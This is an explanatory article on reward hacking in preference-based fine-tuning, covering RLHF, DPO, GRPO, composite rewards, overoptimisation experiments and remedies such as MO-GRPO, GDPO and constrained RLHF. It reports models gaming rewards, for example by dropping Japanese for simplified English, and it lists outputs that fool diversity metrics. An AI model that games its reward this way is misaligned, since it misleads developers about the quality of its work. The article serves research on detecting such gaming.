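# Reward hacking of composite rewards in preference-based fine-tuning, and how to detect it

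## What does preference-based fine-tuning optimise, and what counts as reward hacking?

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model can already continue text and follow instructions, but its developers want its answers to be more helpful, clearer and less likely to mislead. Nobody knows how to write these qualities down as a formula, so developers use comparisons. A person, or another model standing in for a person, picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training moves the model towards the kind of answer that is preferred.

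Preference-based fine-tuning turns comparisons between answers into a numerical reward, which an optimisation algorithm then increases. The reward is only a proxy for what the developers want. Sometimes it rises because the answers have gained a feature that scores well, such as extra length, without getting better. Researchers call this reward hacking.

### From comparisons to a score

The usual method of preference-based fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: developers train a language model that can answer questions; they collect preference data and fit a reward model to it; then they optimise the language model by sampling its answers and rating them with the reward model. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model being trained is the *policy*, a distribution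 π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. The *reference model*, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the initial policy.

The raw material is the *preference pair*: two responses to one prompt, one of which the rater chose and one of which the rater rejected. To get from pairs to scores, researchers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

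P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will choose each one half the time. If A scores one point higher, the predicted probability that raters prefer it is about 73 per cent, and if A scores three points higher, it is about 95 per cent. Raters should therefore pick the lower-scoring response fairly often when the scores are close. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

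The *reward model* is a network that learns these scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the common construction, which takes the fine-tuned language model and puts a layer on top that outputs a single number. Training then looks for the parameters that minimise

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

averaged over the dataset, where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one. The loss falls as the chosen response pulls ahead.

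### The objective and two ways of pursuing it

Simply maximising the learned score would be a bad idea, because the reward model has seen only responses of the kind that the reference model produces. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree, and it grows as the policy puts more weight on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. The penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate. Rafailov and colleagues point out that it also preserves some diversity in the output and stops the policy from collapsing onto single high-reward answers.

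Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the older way to optimise this objective. It subtracts the penalty from the reward, so each response receives r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). A second network, the critic, estimates the expected reward. PPO then makes responses that score above the estimate more likely and the others less likely, in small steps that keep each new policy close to the previous one.

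Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the critic; according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), that network is typically as large as the policy itself. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group as its own yardstick. In the notation of *Multi-hop Reasoning via Early Knowledge Alignment* (2025), the advantage of response i is

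A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

and the policy shifts towards responses with positive advantage, again in clipped steps and with a KL penalty. Any part of the reward that is the same for the whole group cancels. What remains gets rescaled to a standard size, so a group whose rewards differ by a hair can push the policy as hard as a group whose rewards differ widely.

### How DPO does without a reward model

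Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective by algebra. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the KL-regularised problem. For any reward r, the best policy is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which makes the formula hard to use directly. But it can be solved for the reward:

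r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to one prompt, and the awkward term β log Z(x) is the same for both. It cancels. What is left is a preference model with no reward network in it, and its loss is

−log σ( β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)) )

The quantity β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) is the *implicit reward* of a response. It is high when the policy is more likely than the reference model to produce that response. Training on preference pairs therefore fits a reward and optimises a policy at the same time, with no sampling.

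This loss can push the policy far from the reference model. Suppose that β = 0.1 and that, relative to the reference model, the policy has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The implicit rewards then differ by only 0.14, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers the chosen response is 53 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, the odds between the two responses would have to shift by a factor of 9¹⁰, about three and a half billion. But the gradient weights each pair by how badly the implicit reward currently orders it, so pairs that the policy already separates well contribute little. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, the language model could degenerate without that weight.

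### Proxy, composite, hack

Whichever algorithm does the work, it optimises a *proxy reward*, the measurable quantity that training uses in place of what the designers want. A reward model that has learned from a finite set of comparisons is one kind of proxy. A *composite reward* is a proxy with several parts, in the simplest case

R = q + αd

where q is a quality score, usually from a reward model, d is an auxiliary term such as diversity, length or format, and α is its weight.

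*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve, or that damage, what the designers want. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as optimisation that shifts probability towards outputs that maximise the proxy while degrading the true objective. According to the survey, this seldom looks like total collapse in large models. A reward model combines many considerations into one scalar, which still reflects surface traits such as verbosity, and producing those traits is easier than reasoning better.

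The size of the gap between true and proxy reward, which the survey uses to measure misalignment, is a poor test of hacking. Errors in the proxy matter when they change which response scores higher. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant, which gives every response the wrong score but still ranks them all correctly.

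*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, based on this idea of ranking. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if the proxy ranks some policy strictly above another and the true reward ranks the two strictly the other way. The paper's example is a reward that sums components. A robot earns points for each room it cleans, and the true values are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen. A proxy that gives 1 point per room is safe because it never reverses a true preference. If the kitchen's true value is 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives 2 points for the attic and bedroom together and 1 for the kitchen alone, while the true values are 2.5 and 3. The proxy is hackable even though it counts every room, because its weights are slightly wrong.

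If the set of policies includes every randomised policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Nearly every reward anyone would use is therefore hackable in this sense. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that we cannot tell from hackability alone whether the trained policy does well or badly.

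Laidlaw and colleagues propose a rival definition based on outcomes, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and such a proxy is hackable if the policy that is optimal for it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to what a developer worries about. However, it doesn't count a policy that gains a lot of true reward and then loses most of it as reward hacking, because that policy still earns more than the reference policy.

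### The gold-reward experiments

To observe reward hacking, researchers need to compare true quality with the proxy score throughout training, but human judgements are too expensive to collect at every point. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the *gold* standard. Most later studies copy this workaround. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs and held out the rest. They then optimised policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which they did not use in the optimisation.

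The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it, peaked, and fell. This is *overoptimisation*: continued training that raises the proxy reward while true quality drops. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy (in this formula only), the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d · (a − b log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, it followed d · (a − b d). Both curves rise and then turn down, at d = e^(a/b − 1) and d = a/(2b) respectively. Larger proxy models gave higher peaks, and so did more comparisons, except that below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. A larger policy did not overoptimise faster: with 6 billion parameters in place of 1.2 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

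In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence without any measurable gain in gold score, so its effect resembled early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on their hyperparameters. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, which complicates using KL as a warning sign across methods.

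These are old experiments on GPT-3-era models, but the main pattern has held up. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that a proxy could deliver grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is very slow growth. Their theory also implies that the KL budget should rise only with that logarithm; a policy that drifts faster than its data justify risks overoptimising. They selected and reweighted samples from a fixed model and trained no policy, so the result concerns how much a proxy can support and leaves open what PPO or GRPO would do with it. (DPO shows the same rise and fall, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit.)

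One remedy is to refresh the reward model repeatedly by training the policy for a while, collecting new comparisons on its current outputs, and refitting the reward model to them. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to k such rounds, assuming that a and b stay constant and that distances add up across rounds. The gold score becomes d · (a − b log d + b log k). Its peak is k times as high as with a single round and occurs at k times the distance, so under these assumptions adding rounds always raises the maximum gold score.

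In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once KL passed about 200. Over later rounds, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed and the gold score stopped collapsing, but improvements levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every design they tried. The best method pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original checkpoint each time, so the KL distances did not add up across rounds, as Gao and colleagues had assumed they would. Policies that continued from the previous round did badly because they could not recover from earlier overoptimisation.

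All three studies are limited as evidence about human preferences because a gold model is itself a learned scorer. If it shares a flaw with the proxy, a hack that exploits that flaw looks like an improvement, so the curves may well understate reward hacking. The curves also cover only a single learned score with no auxiliary term.

### Three things that look like hacking

When the reward is composite, the quality score can fall without reward hacking. Suppose α = 0.5, and a typical response starts with q = 0.8 and d = 0.2, for a total reward q + αd of 0.9. After training, q is 0.7 and d is 0.6, for a total of 1.0. If the responses are more varied in the way the designers intended, the policy has traded quality for diversity at the rate set by α. This is not hacking, even if the designers later regret their choice of α. But if d rose because the policy added irrelevant words, which the diversity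 measure counts and no reader values, then the policy is hacking the reward. True diversity is still 0.2, and the total that the designers care about has fallen from 0.9 to 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8. The logged values of q and d are identical in the two cases, so telling them apart requires examining the responses or using a diversity measure that played no part in training.

A rater who carelessly picks the worse response puts an error into the data, but reward hacking occurs only when optimisation exploits an error. Much label noise does not lead to hacking. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score always increases the gold reward, though by less than the proxy score suggests. When Aouad and colleagues drew their labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, so that 33.6 per cent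 of them disagreed with the gold ranking, the same slow growth law still fitted, only slightly less closely. Systematic errors are the dangerous ones, but not all of them lead to hacking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) separates two cases. If a bad output gets a higher proxy reward than the truly best output, maximising the proxy can end in hacking. If its proxy reward is merely above the policy's current average, training may stall near it for a while and improve more slowly, but does not end in hacking.

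Fine-tuning also tends to reduce the variety of responses, and the formula for the optimal policy predicts this even for a flawless reward. If the reference model produces two responses equally often, their rewards differ by one point, and β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces the better response e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as often as the other. The worse response may have been perfectly acceptable, but its near disappearance follows from the objective and exploits no flaw in the reward, as long as the remaining responses are good. Designers who want more variety have a reason to add a diversity term, which gives optimisation a second quantity to increase.

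### A borderline case

Wahi proposes a practical signal of overoptimisation, which is that the proxy rises from one step to the next while an independent assessment of the task falls. He adds that this signal misses some cases, including an example of his own. In a production system that identified defects, an automatic procedure revised the prompt and a judge model scored the rationales in the output. One revision adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The share of rationales that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the precision of defect identification did not change, so the signal did not appear.

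This should count as reward hacking, because the pass rate more than tripled through copied vocabulary that did nothing for the task, and a developer who read the rise as progress would have been wrong. It is not overoptimisation on Wahi's signal, since nothing measurable got worse. Judged by precision, it also doesn't meet the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, because the system did no worse than at the start. The pass rate and precision would not have been enough to identify reward hacking without evidence of the copying, because precision is only one aspect of quality and the rationales could have improved in some way it misses. If the people who read the rationales needed those exact terms, this would not be reward hacking, because the new wording would serve them.

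The case involves a single system, and only its prompt was revised, not the model's weights. The definition still applies because it concerns how the score rose, not which part of the system changed. If the developers had added pass rate and precision into one composite reward, the total would have risen sharply while precision stayed the same.

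## Why does adding a term to the reward create new ways to exploit it?

A diversity term in the reward means a policy can raise its reward without improving its answers, or even while making them worse. How much quality it loses depends on the weight α, how widely the two scores vary between responses, and whether training pushes either score past the range in which it tracks what people want.

### The weight sets an exchange rate

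Under R = q + αd, where q is quality and d is diversity, any change that loses less than α units of quality for each unit of diversity it gains raises the reward. Here d could measure how much a response's wording differs from that of other answers to the same prompt. The following example uses four invented responses to one prompt, with α = 0.5.

| Response | Quality q | Diversity d | R = q + 0.5d |
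|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.900 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.950 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.075 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.850 |

C has the lowest quality and the highest reward. Replacing A with C loses 0.20 of quality and gains 0.75 of diversity, or about 0.27 of quality lost per unit of diversity gained. The reward rises as long as that ratio is below 0.5, the weight on diversity. If C's extra diversity is worthless to readers, the weight determines how much damage the policy can do, because every 0.1 of added diversity offsets a loss of 0.05 in quality.

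How much quality can be lost depends on the range of d as well as on α. If d runs from 0 to 1, a response with d = 1 earns a higher reward than A if its quality is above 0.40. If d has no upper limit, as with a raw count of distinct words, a large enough d can make up for any loss of quality, which is one reason to bound such terms.

The KL penalty reduces the effect but does not remove it. Suppose the reference model produces the four responses equally often, so that average quality is 0.71, and let β = 0.1. By the formula for the optimal policy, training on q alone would raise average quality to 0.77, while training on R would lower it to 0.64. C would then make up 64 per cent of the output.

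Lowering α helps only once it is smaller than the amount the rest of the reward falls per unit of diversity gained. At α = 0.3, C still has the highest reward, and A overtakes it only when α falls below 0.27. Designers who want something like B, the compromise between them, can't give it the highest reward by tuning α, because B beats A only when α is above 0.375 and beats C only when α is below 0.143.

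### The score that varies more steers training

A score that is nearly the same for every response can't separate good responses from bad ones, however large its weight. So a term's influence depends on its spread as well as its weight. Suppose that, across the responses to a prompt, q has a standard deviation of 0.05, d has one of 0.20, and the two are uncorrelated. With α = 0.5, the variance of R is

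0.05² + (0.5 × 0.20)² = 0.0025 + 0.0100 = 0.0125

If the scores are roughly normal, responses whose reward is one standard deviation (0.112) above average get only 0.022 of that from higher quality and 0.089 from diversity. Training that favours such responses therefore gets about 80 per cent of the increase in reward from diversity, even though α = 0.5 appears to give quality twice the weight of diversity.

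GRPO's normalisation doesn't correct this imbalance, because dividing by the standard deviation of the total reward rescales quality and diversity by the same factor. It can also make the imbalance worse on prompts that the policy already answers well. In a group of just A and D, for example, the two responses are equally good, and their rewards of 0.90 and 0.85 differ only because of diversity. Normalisation turns these rewards into advantages of +1 and −1, so the policy makes a full-sized update based on diversity alone.

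Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, turned the point about spread into a theorem. For a very large group, the correlation between one component of the reward and GRPO's advantage is

Corr(R_i, A) = (σ_i² + X_i) / (σ · σ_i)

where σ_i is the standard deviation of that component, σ is that of the total, and X_i is the sum of its covariances with the other components. In the example above, the correlation is 0.45 for quality and 0.89 for diversity.

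The covariance term matters most when the components conflict. With these spreads, the correlation between R and quality turns negative once the correlation between q and d falls below −0.5, and updates that raise R then tend to lower quality. This could not happen if the two weighted components had equal spreads. An auxiliary term with a wide spread therefore does harm even when it conflicts only moderately with quality.

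MO-GRPO, the remedy that Ichihara and colleagues propose, normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results:

A_i = (q_i − mean(q)) / std(q) + (d_i − mean(d)) / std(d)

The table shows what this does to the four responses if they form one group. The last column halves the diversity part after normalisation.

| Response | GRPO on q + 0.5d | Separate normalisation, equal weights | Separate normalisation, diversity weighted 0.5 |
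|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.52 | +0.20 | +0.59 |
| B | +0.07 | −0.29 | −0.50 |
| C | +1.57 | +0.18 | −0.54 |
| D | −1.12 | −0.09 | +0.44 |

GRPO makes A less likely and C much more likely. With separate normalisation and equal weights, A's advantage is slightly higher than C's. All the advantages are then small, because quality and diversity have a correlation of −0.98 in this group and nearly cancel.

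The original α has no effect in MO-GRPO because multiplying d by any positive number multiplies its standard deviation by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change. Designers who care more about quality have to apply a weight after normalising, as in the last column, where A and D gain and B and C lose. Ichihara and colleagues weight both rewards equally and leave other weightings to future work. They acknowledge that equal weights are a poor fit when one objective matters more or one reward model is less reliable.

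### What happened when researchers normalised each reward separately

In their main experiment, Ichihara and colleagues trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into Japanese. The reward was the sum of BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and jReadability, which scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. They plot the spread of both scores for one training run, in which jReadability consistently varied more than BLEURT.

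Under GRPO, Llama's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model first avoided difficult Japanese words, then eventually stopped using Japanese and returned simplified English, which scored 0.99 for readability in the paper's example. GPT-4o-mini, a judge model not used in training, preferred the GRPO-trained model to the original in only 35.6 per cent of comparisons. It preferred the MO-GRPO-trained model to the original in 68.8 per cent, and that model scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy.

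GRPO also lowered the accuracy scores of the other two models, but the judge still preferred the GRPO versions to the originals in 66.0 and 53.0 per cent of comparisons. It preferred the MO-GRPO versions more often, in 76.8 and 88.8 per cent. Sampling more responses per prompt worsened the imbalance under GRPO. When the group grew from two responses to six, one model's readability score rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and its accuracy score fell from 0.67 to 0.64.

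A second experiment, on translation into Chinese, helps to separate the effect of the flaw in the readability score from the effect of the score's spread. Llama produced non-Chinese output 14.7 per cent of the time before training, 68.7 per cent after GRPO and 5.6 per cent after MO-GRPO. The researchers then added a heavy penalty for output in the wrong language to the readability score. GRPO's rate fell to 1.2 per cent, and the judge preferred its translations to the original model's in 71.5 per cent of comparisons, close to the 74.0 per cent for MO-GRPO. The exploit needed both a readability score that rated the wrong language highly and a spread that let this score dominate, so fixing either one removed most of the damage.

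Ichihara and colleagues also tried normalising each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation estimated in advance, which avoided the exploit nearly as well as normalising within each group. They caution that this method needs an extra pass over the data and can become unstable when the statistics differ between domains.

Their test closest to ordinary preference-based fine-tuning combined a 7-billion-parameter reward model with a term that rewarded responses close in length to a reference answer. Reward models tend to score longer answers higher, so the two conflicted. GRPO raised Llama's reward-model score from 5.26 to 5.56, while its length score fell from 0.42 to 0.37. An auxiliary term can therefore be neglected in a composite reward, as well as dominate it. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when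 two important objectives conflict, but a developer who wanted better answers would have gained almost nothing from the run. They report no independent judgement of quality for this test, so it is unclear whether GRPO's higher score reflected better answers.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) arrived at nearly the same method while addressing a different problem, which is that GRPO loses information when it adds rewards together. Suppose each group has two responses, scored on two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1 in one group and 0 and 2 in another, GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both, although the better response in the second group met both goals instead of one. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, which gives ±0.71 in the first group and ±1.41 in the second. It then rescales the summed advantages across the whole training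 batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this step, training occasionally failed to converge.

Normalising each reward separately doesn't recover every difference between responses. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses have rewards (1, 1, 0) on one goal and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. Liu and colleagues state that GDPO's would not be, but although each normalised reward is non-zero, the two for each response are opposites and cancel when added with equal weights. GDPO gives these responses different advantages only if one goal has a larger weight.

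In five training runs on tool calling, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 32.8 per cent with GDPO, compared with 30.2 per cent with GRPO. Its formatting was correct in 80.7 per cent of cases with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, but that model never learned the format, scoring 0 per cent for formatting.

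Mathematics experiments comparing GRPO and GDPO show that a model can learn to satisfy an easy auxiliary term early in training while its correctness falls. The reward combined credit for a correct final answer with a point for staying under 4,000 tokens. Under both methods, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, and its correctness dropped over the same period. GDPO then recovered more of the lost correctness, while correctness under GRPO began to decline again after about 400 steps.

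On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 55.4 per cent to 50.2 after training with GRPO and to 53.1 with GDPO. The share of its answers that broke the length limit fell from 85.6 per cent to 2.1 with GRPO and 0.2 with GDPO. GDPO's better normalisation reduced the loss of accuracy on this test but did not eliminate it. On some easier benchmarks, accuracy rose while answers got shorter.

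When Liu and colleagues cut the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of over-long answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It clearly rose only at 0.25. This fits the exchange-rate argument: if shortening an answer usually sacrifices little correctness, it still raises the total reward at half the weight, just as C still beats A when α falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Liu and colleagues had more success with a gate that grants the length reward only to correct answers.

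These results transfer only partly to preference-based fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues graded answers, code and formats by rule, whereas a learned quality score contains errors. When a group's responses are equally good, their scores differ only because of these errors, and dividing by the small standard deviation of q magnifies the differences. Separate normalisation could therefore give noise the same influence as a real difference in quality. Other researchers have nonetheless begun to use GDPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), for instance, uses it to train a model that searches for information.

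### Each score stops tracking quality at its own point

A composite reward can fail later in training even when its weights are sensible and its component scores have similar spreads. Each component is a proxy for quality and may stop being useful at a different score. Early stopping works for a single reward because quality has one peak to stop at, but in a composite, raising one score may still improve quality when another has already risen past the point where increases help.

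Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) believed their paper, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, was the first to study this problem. They used GPT-2, which was small even then, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The model's task was to write the next utterance after a snippet of conversation from DailyDialog, a collection of human dialogues. One reward was METEOR, which measures how closely the words and phrasing match the dataset's reply. The other came from a classifier and was 1 if the model's reply had the same intent as the dataset's reply (asking a question, for example, or giving information) and 0 otherwise.

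The researchers first trained policies with PPO on one reward at a time, with no KL penalty and five random seeds for each. As either reward increased, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the reward value at which the score starts to fall the *proxy point*.

To see whether the two rewards interact, they plotted the evaluation score from these runs against both METEOR and intent and fitted a surface to the points. The surface peaked at a different pair of scores from the two turning points measured separately. How far it helps to raise METEOR therefore depends on the intent score, and measuring each turning point on its own gives the wrong targets. The evidence for the peak's exact location is weak, because the surface was a degree-10 polynomial fitted to runs that each pursued only one of the rewards, and no run reached the peak.

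They then used the joint turning point as a target: 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR. Their most successful method asks the policy to stay as close as possible to the reference model while hitting both targets. If v_i is the policy's expected score on reward i and θ_i is the target, the method works with

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) + Σ μ_i (v_i − θ_i)

The policy is trained to increase this quantity, and each weight μ_i, a Lagrange multiplier, changes in proportion to θ_i − v_i. While a score is below its target, its weight grows and training focuses more on raising that score. Once the score passes the target, the weight shrinks and can become negative, which penalizes higher scores. These changing weights replace the fixed α of an ordinary composite reward.

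Another version required each score only to reach its target and kept the weights from going below zero. This allowed a score to rise past its target while training optimised something else, as happened with the intent score. A further version maximised the usual weighted sum but capped each score at its target.

The two versions that stayed close to the reference model got the highest evaluation scores, with the one that held scores exactly at their targets slightly ahead. The capped version did worse, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training in which the weights oscillated. The comparison with ordinary PPO was reasonably fair, because they chose PPO's fixed weights from ten trial runs, the same number they had used to find the targets. When they trained for three times as long, the constrained method also held up better than PPO.

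Lowering the targets by 10 per cent made the evaluation score rise faster but level off sooner, while raising them by 10 per cent led the policy to overoptimise. Targets from the joint surface worked better than the two separate turning points. A search procedure that adjusts the targets during a single, longer run, based on periodic checks of the evaluation score, avoids the need for many preliminary runs. It performed well with much less total computation, but it sometimes settled on a local peak, and its starting guess was fairly likely to be reasonable because the range of achievable targets was small.

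The experiment's weak point is the evaluation score, which stood in for human judgement. It averaged three measures of word overlap with the original reply and three that the researchers class as diversity measures, including the length of the longest output. They state in an appendix that they chose the score to rise and then fall under both rewards, not to model human preferences. The experiment shows that such turning points, where they exist, can shift when rewards are combined, and that holding each reward at its target can work, but it therefore can't show that turning points are common. The researchers also used the score both to set the targets and to judge the results, so a developer would need repeated access to a trustworthy measure of quality to do the same.

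Some flawed rewards have no useful turning point. Wahi constructs a toy example with a small set of possible outputs and a starting true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrates outputs that are rare at first, optimisation raises the true reward to about 0.67 before it falls to 0.40. When the proxy's largest error is on an output that is already common, the true reward declines from the start. An auxiliary term could have the same effect if it overrates a feature that the reference model often produces, and the best target would then be the level at which training began.

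Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, retested the constrained approach on a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, using one learned reward at a time rather than a composite. The proxy reward models had 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters, and the gold model had 8 billion. The constraint kept the proxy score near the target, but the gold score continued to change. They conclude that the proxy score alone may not be enough to tell when overoptimisation begins. They were comparing the approach with their own method, which did better.

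Their data suggest why a fixed proxy score gives so little assurance. They compared responses from training with responses from the initial model and checked whether the proxy and gold models preferred the same one. The two models agreed 75.9 per cent of the time when the new response contained only tokens plausible under the reward model's training data, and 58.1 per cent of the time otherwise. Responses with implausible tokens became more common as training went on. A policy can thus keep the same proxy score while moving to responses that the reward model judges inaccurately. A diversity target has the same weakness, since a policy can hold d at 0.6 with either real variety or filler.

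## How do models exploit a diversity term?

The kind of filler that raises a diversity score depends on how the designers measure diversity. According to *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), responses that are irrelevant, malformed, needlessly long or different only on the surface can exploit an objective that rewards diversity alone. Adding a quality score discourages these, but only in the parts of a response that the quality score covers. In two documented cases, a model answered mathematics problems correctly and then kept writing about something else.

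### Four measures and the outputs that fool them

The diversity measures that take the least compute count n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. *Distinct-n* is the number of different n-grams in a text, or in a pooled set of texts, divided by the total number. If a model answers "The capital is Paris" ten times, the pool has 40 words, of which 4 are different, so distinct-1 is 0.10. If the model then adds ten nonsense words to each answer without repeating any, the pool has 104 different words out of 140, and distinct-1 rises to 0.74 even though the model is still giving the same answer.

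Distinct-n also favours short texts, because words have less chance to recur in them. *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (2023) reports that a model rewarded for both factual accuracy and lexical diversity started to leave its explanations unfinished. A diversity measure that favours short texts would encourage this.

*Self-BLEU* is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts. It scores each response against all the others and averages the results. A low value means high diversity, so researchers often report 1 minus self-BLEU. Self-BLEU ignores repetition within a response. Ten responses, each a different word repeated a hundred times, would get nearly perfect diversity on self-BLEU but a distinct-1 of only 0.01. The same answer in ten languages would score as highly diverse on both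 measures. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) also cites work that found self-BLEU weak at detecting mode collapse, in which a model produces only a few kinds of output.

To compare responses by meaning rather than wording, researchers use an *embedding model*, which turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The distance between two responses is usually 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and diversity is the average distance over all pairs. A few widely separated clusters of near-duplicates can score highly on this measure, a flaw that *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes as well known.

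Suppose a model can give four answers, A to D, where A and B are 0.9 apart and every other pair is 0.5 apart. If it gives each answer once, the average distance between pairs is 0.57. If it gives A twice and B twice, the average rises to 0.60, because four of the six pairs are 0.9 apart and only the two pairs of duplicates are at zero. A policy that maximises average distance would therefore drop C and D.

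The *determinant* of a similarity matrix avoids this. Each entry of the matrix L is the dot product of two responses' embeddings, which have length one. The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the embeddings span, and duplicates reduce that volume to zero. For two responses with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so it is zero for duplicates and 1 for unrelated texts. In the four-answer example, it is 0.29 when each answer appears once and zero when A and B each appear twice.

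A determinant-based diversity term does not measure relevance. A recipe, a tax form, a match report and a sonnet would score close to the maximum as four answers to one arithmetic question. The term prevents a policy from getting a high score with duplicates, but the policy can still get one with answers that differ in ways unrelated to the question.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, considered lexical and semantic measures so open to hacking that they used them only for evaluation. Their reward instead favours an even spread of genre, style and tone, and character names that other stories in the group do not use. A model could still weaken the penalty for shared names by mentioning many characters in a story, so they capped the number that count.

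### How DQO rewards a group of responses

Chen and colleagues built their method, Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), on the determinant. For each prompt the policy samples k responses, and training maximises the expected value of

Σ r(x, y_i) + α log det L − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the sum runs over the k responses and r is the quality reward.

When two responses are nearly identical, the determinant is close to zero and its logarithm is a large negative number, which can outweigh the quality scores. Chen and colleagues found that this destabilised training unless α was carefully chosen. They therefore add the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and use log det(L + I), which always lies between 0 and k.

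To work out how much each response contributes, they compare the group with and without it. The diversity credit of response i is

log [ det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I) ]

where L₋ᵢ is the matrix for the other responses. Take a group of four in which the other three responses are identical. A response that repeats them earns log 1.25, or 0.22, and a response unrelated to them earns log 2, or 0.69. The difference of 0.47, multiplied by α, is roughly what the policy stands to gain by saying something else. Chen and colleagues divide the quality rewards by their empirical maximum, so that the best responses get about 1. With α = 1, a response that gives up half the quality scale to be different is therefore no better off.

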